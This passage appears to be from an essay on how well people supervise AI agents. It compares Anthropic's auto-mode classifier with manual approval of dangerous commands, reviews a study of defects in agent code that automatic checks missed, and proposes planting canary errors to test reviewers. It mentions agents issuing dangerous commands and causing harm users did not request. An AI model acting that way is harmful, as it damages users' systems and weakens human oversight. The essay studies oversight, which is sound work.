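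Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Auto mode, in which an automatic classifier reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. People refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so adding their review to the classifier's would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The drop is consistent with fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't fully explain the missed commands, since testers missed about five-sixths of them even early in a session.

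Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used it to justify making auto mode the default. The testers worked on a practice system, where a mistake would not have harmed them, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. Because the comparison covers only dangerous commands, it doesn't show how many harmless ones the classifier would have blocked. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automatic review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that it still missed 11 per cent.

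Anthropic also reports that among real sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

### Checking without finding the fault

People can also miss an error while working hard to find one. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some deliberately checked less when little was at stake, but others realised only afterwards that they had accepted something without checking it. One said that a non-existent article cited by an AI "snapped me out of it".

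The researchers then had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed a set of automatic checks, so the fault was obvious. In the remaining two it contained a defect that the checks didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants did at least one check beyond the required one in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness doesn't explain most of these failures.

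| Why the defect remained | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant never checked for a specific risk | 29 |
| She checked for a different risk | 5 |
| She produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| She recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In one task, for example, the code that calculated a customer's bill ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its work might not have exposed the error. A participant could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should have left a balance of zero, but only if she already suspected a problem with refunds.

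Seeing an obvious failure may have made people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the second group had only six people. The results also depended heavily on the defect, and success rates ranged from 8 to 75 per cent across tasks.

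### Loss of skill

In the same study, people who rated themselves as advanced programmers fixed 57.1 per cent of the silent defects, compared with 39.1 per cent for intermediate programmers and 16.7 per cent for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The study included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but the pattern suggests that supervising an agent well depends on being able to do the work oneself.

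If so, people who stop doing the work may gradually become worse supervisors. One interviewee said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI. Bainbridge noticed that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, and warned that later generations would not have those skills.

Students may already be in the position of that later generation. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students spent less time on maths problems with generative AI and retained less knowledge. It says calculators and spreadsheets also made people faster, but without the same loss, because they left the reasoning to the student. The paper attributes the decline to cognitive surrender, partly because the effect varied with age and supervision. That is an inference about what students were doing. The finding also concerns failing to learn a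 skill, which is different from losing one. A claim about lost skill most needs measurements of the same experts before and after long use of AI, and neither this paper nor the programming study has them.

### When approval is reasonable

A high approval rate may just mean that the agent's work is good. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them are bad. A perfect reviewer approves the other 970, or 97 per cent. Someone who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97 per cent, but catches only about one of the bad ones.

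Delegating can also be a considered choice. Anthropic reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupt it more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise, from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. When Anthropic's own staff used Claude Code, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

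This reading of the observational data is plausible, but there are others. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. An interruption also doesn't always mean someone caught a mistake. About 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

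Shaw and Nave agree that surrender isn't always irrational, since deferring to a more accurate system can be the best policy. Their figures support this. Participants who consulted the chatbot rejected 20.2 per cent of its wrong answers and 7.3 per cent of its right ones. If they rejected answers at the same rates from an AI that is wrong one time in ten, they would reject about two wrong answers and seven right ones in every 100. By the override condition, their review would make the result worse.

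Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents differ from earlier tools that people learned to trust sensibly. A search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This is a good reason to expect agents to be harder to supervise, but it doesn't show that any particular user is wrong to delegate.

A user who clicks through approval requests without checking them may think she is deciding each action, and her employer may think so too. She is then likely to end up in a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures she had little control over. A user who switches the requests off knows that she isn't deciding each action, and can arrange other protection, such as a backup.

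### Testing whether the person still decides

Planting known errors can show how much a reviewer catches, even when the agent rarely makes mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting such errors, which they call canaries, and both Anthropic and Dissanayake's team used a version of them. But a low catch rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewer was inattentive or had good reason to leave the work to the agent. For example, someone who has sensibly decided not to check spelling in code comments will miss every spelling error planted there.

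A better test would first ask each user which kinds of action she wants to judge herself and which she is content to leave to the agent. The organisation would then plant errors in both kinds of action at random times, and stop them from taking effect whatever she decided. It would also count the sound actions she refused, because a user who refused everything would catch every error.

| Result | Likely explanation |
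|---|---|
| She catches errors in the actions she reserved and misses the others | Reasoned delegation |
| She catches reserved errors early in a session but not later | Fatigue |
| She misses reserved errors, but catches them when told to look again | Inattention or deference |
| She misses them even with a warning and enough time | Lack of skill or information |

About 20 planted errors would often be enough for a clear result. Someone who catches half of them on average has a 98 per cent chance of catching at least six. Someone who catches 14 per cent, close to the rate among Anthropic's testers, has only a 5 per cent chance.

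The errors would have to be rare, however. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. One of Dissanayake's participants began to suspect traps after learning about a missed defect, and checked more thoroughly afterwards. If an organisation planted one error per 500 requests, a single user would have to review 10,000 requests to see 20 planted errors. Pooling a team's results would be quicker. It would also reduce the danger, raised by Mitchell and colleagues, that employers could use such tests to watch and rank their workers. The planted errors would also need to resemble the agent's real mistakes, since some errors are far easier to find than others.

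### What might help

Having a person judge before seeing the AI's answer should prevent anchoring. It also creates a record of what she thought, so an organisation can see how often the outcome follows her view. The evidence that it improves the result is mixed. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first did no better than those who consulted the model from the start, but the procedure in *Beyond AI advice*, which kept the two judgements separate, was more accurate than AI advice. Judging first also takes time, so it suits a diagnosis or a plan better than a long series of commands.

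**Fewer, more important approvals.** Users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of permission requests, which suggests that they exercise more judgement over plans. The gap could also arise because plans are wrong more often or depend more on taste. Anthropic's experiment gives a stronger reason to stop relying on people to approve routine commands, but it did not test whether people would catch more if they faced fewer requests. Even its fresh testers caught only about 17 per cent, so reducing the number of requests may achieve little unless people are also told what is at stake in the remaining ones. Sumner directed the translation of Bun mostly through the more important decisions.

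Dissanayake and colleagues gave participants feedback on their results after the first three tasks. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 27.8 to 51.4 per cent. More of their checks addressed a relevant risk, and they interpreted the evidence better, though they didn't check more often and their confidence hardly changed. Everyone received the feedback, so practice with the tasks may explain part of the improvement. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, cognitive surrender persisted even when participants were paid for right answers and given feedback on each answer. Feedback therefore seems promising but insufficient.

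To maintain operators' skills, Bainbridge suggested having them control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impractical. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that experts regularly work without AI for the same reason. The link between programming skill and finding silent defects makes it plausible that such practice would help people catch errors, but none of these studies tested this. An employer could test it by randomly assigning some programmers to write code unaided for half a day a week, then comparing how many planted errors each group caught a year later. The practice would take up a tenth of their working time. Bainbridge thought operators may need the most training where automation works best, because they rarely have to intervene.
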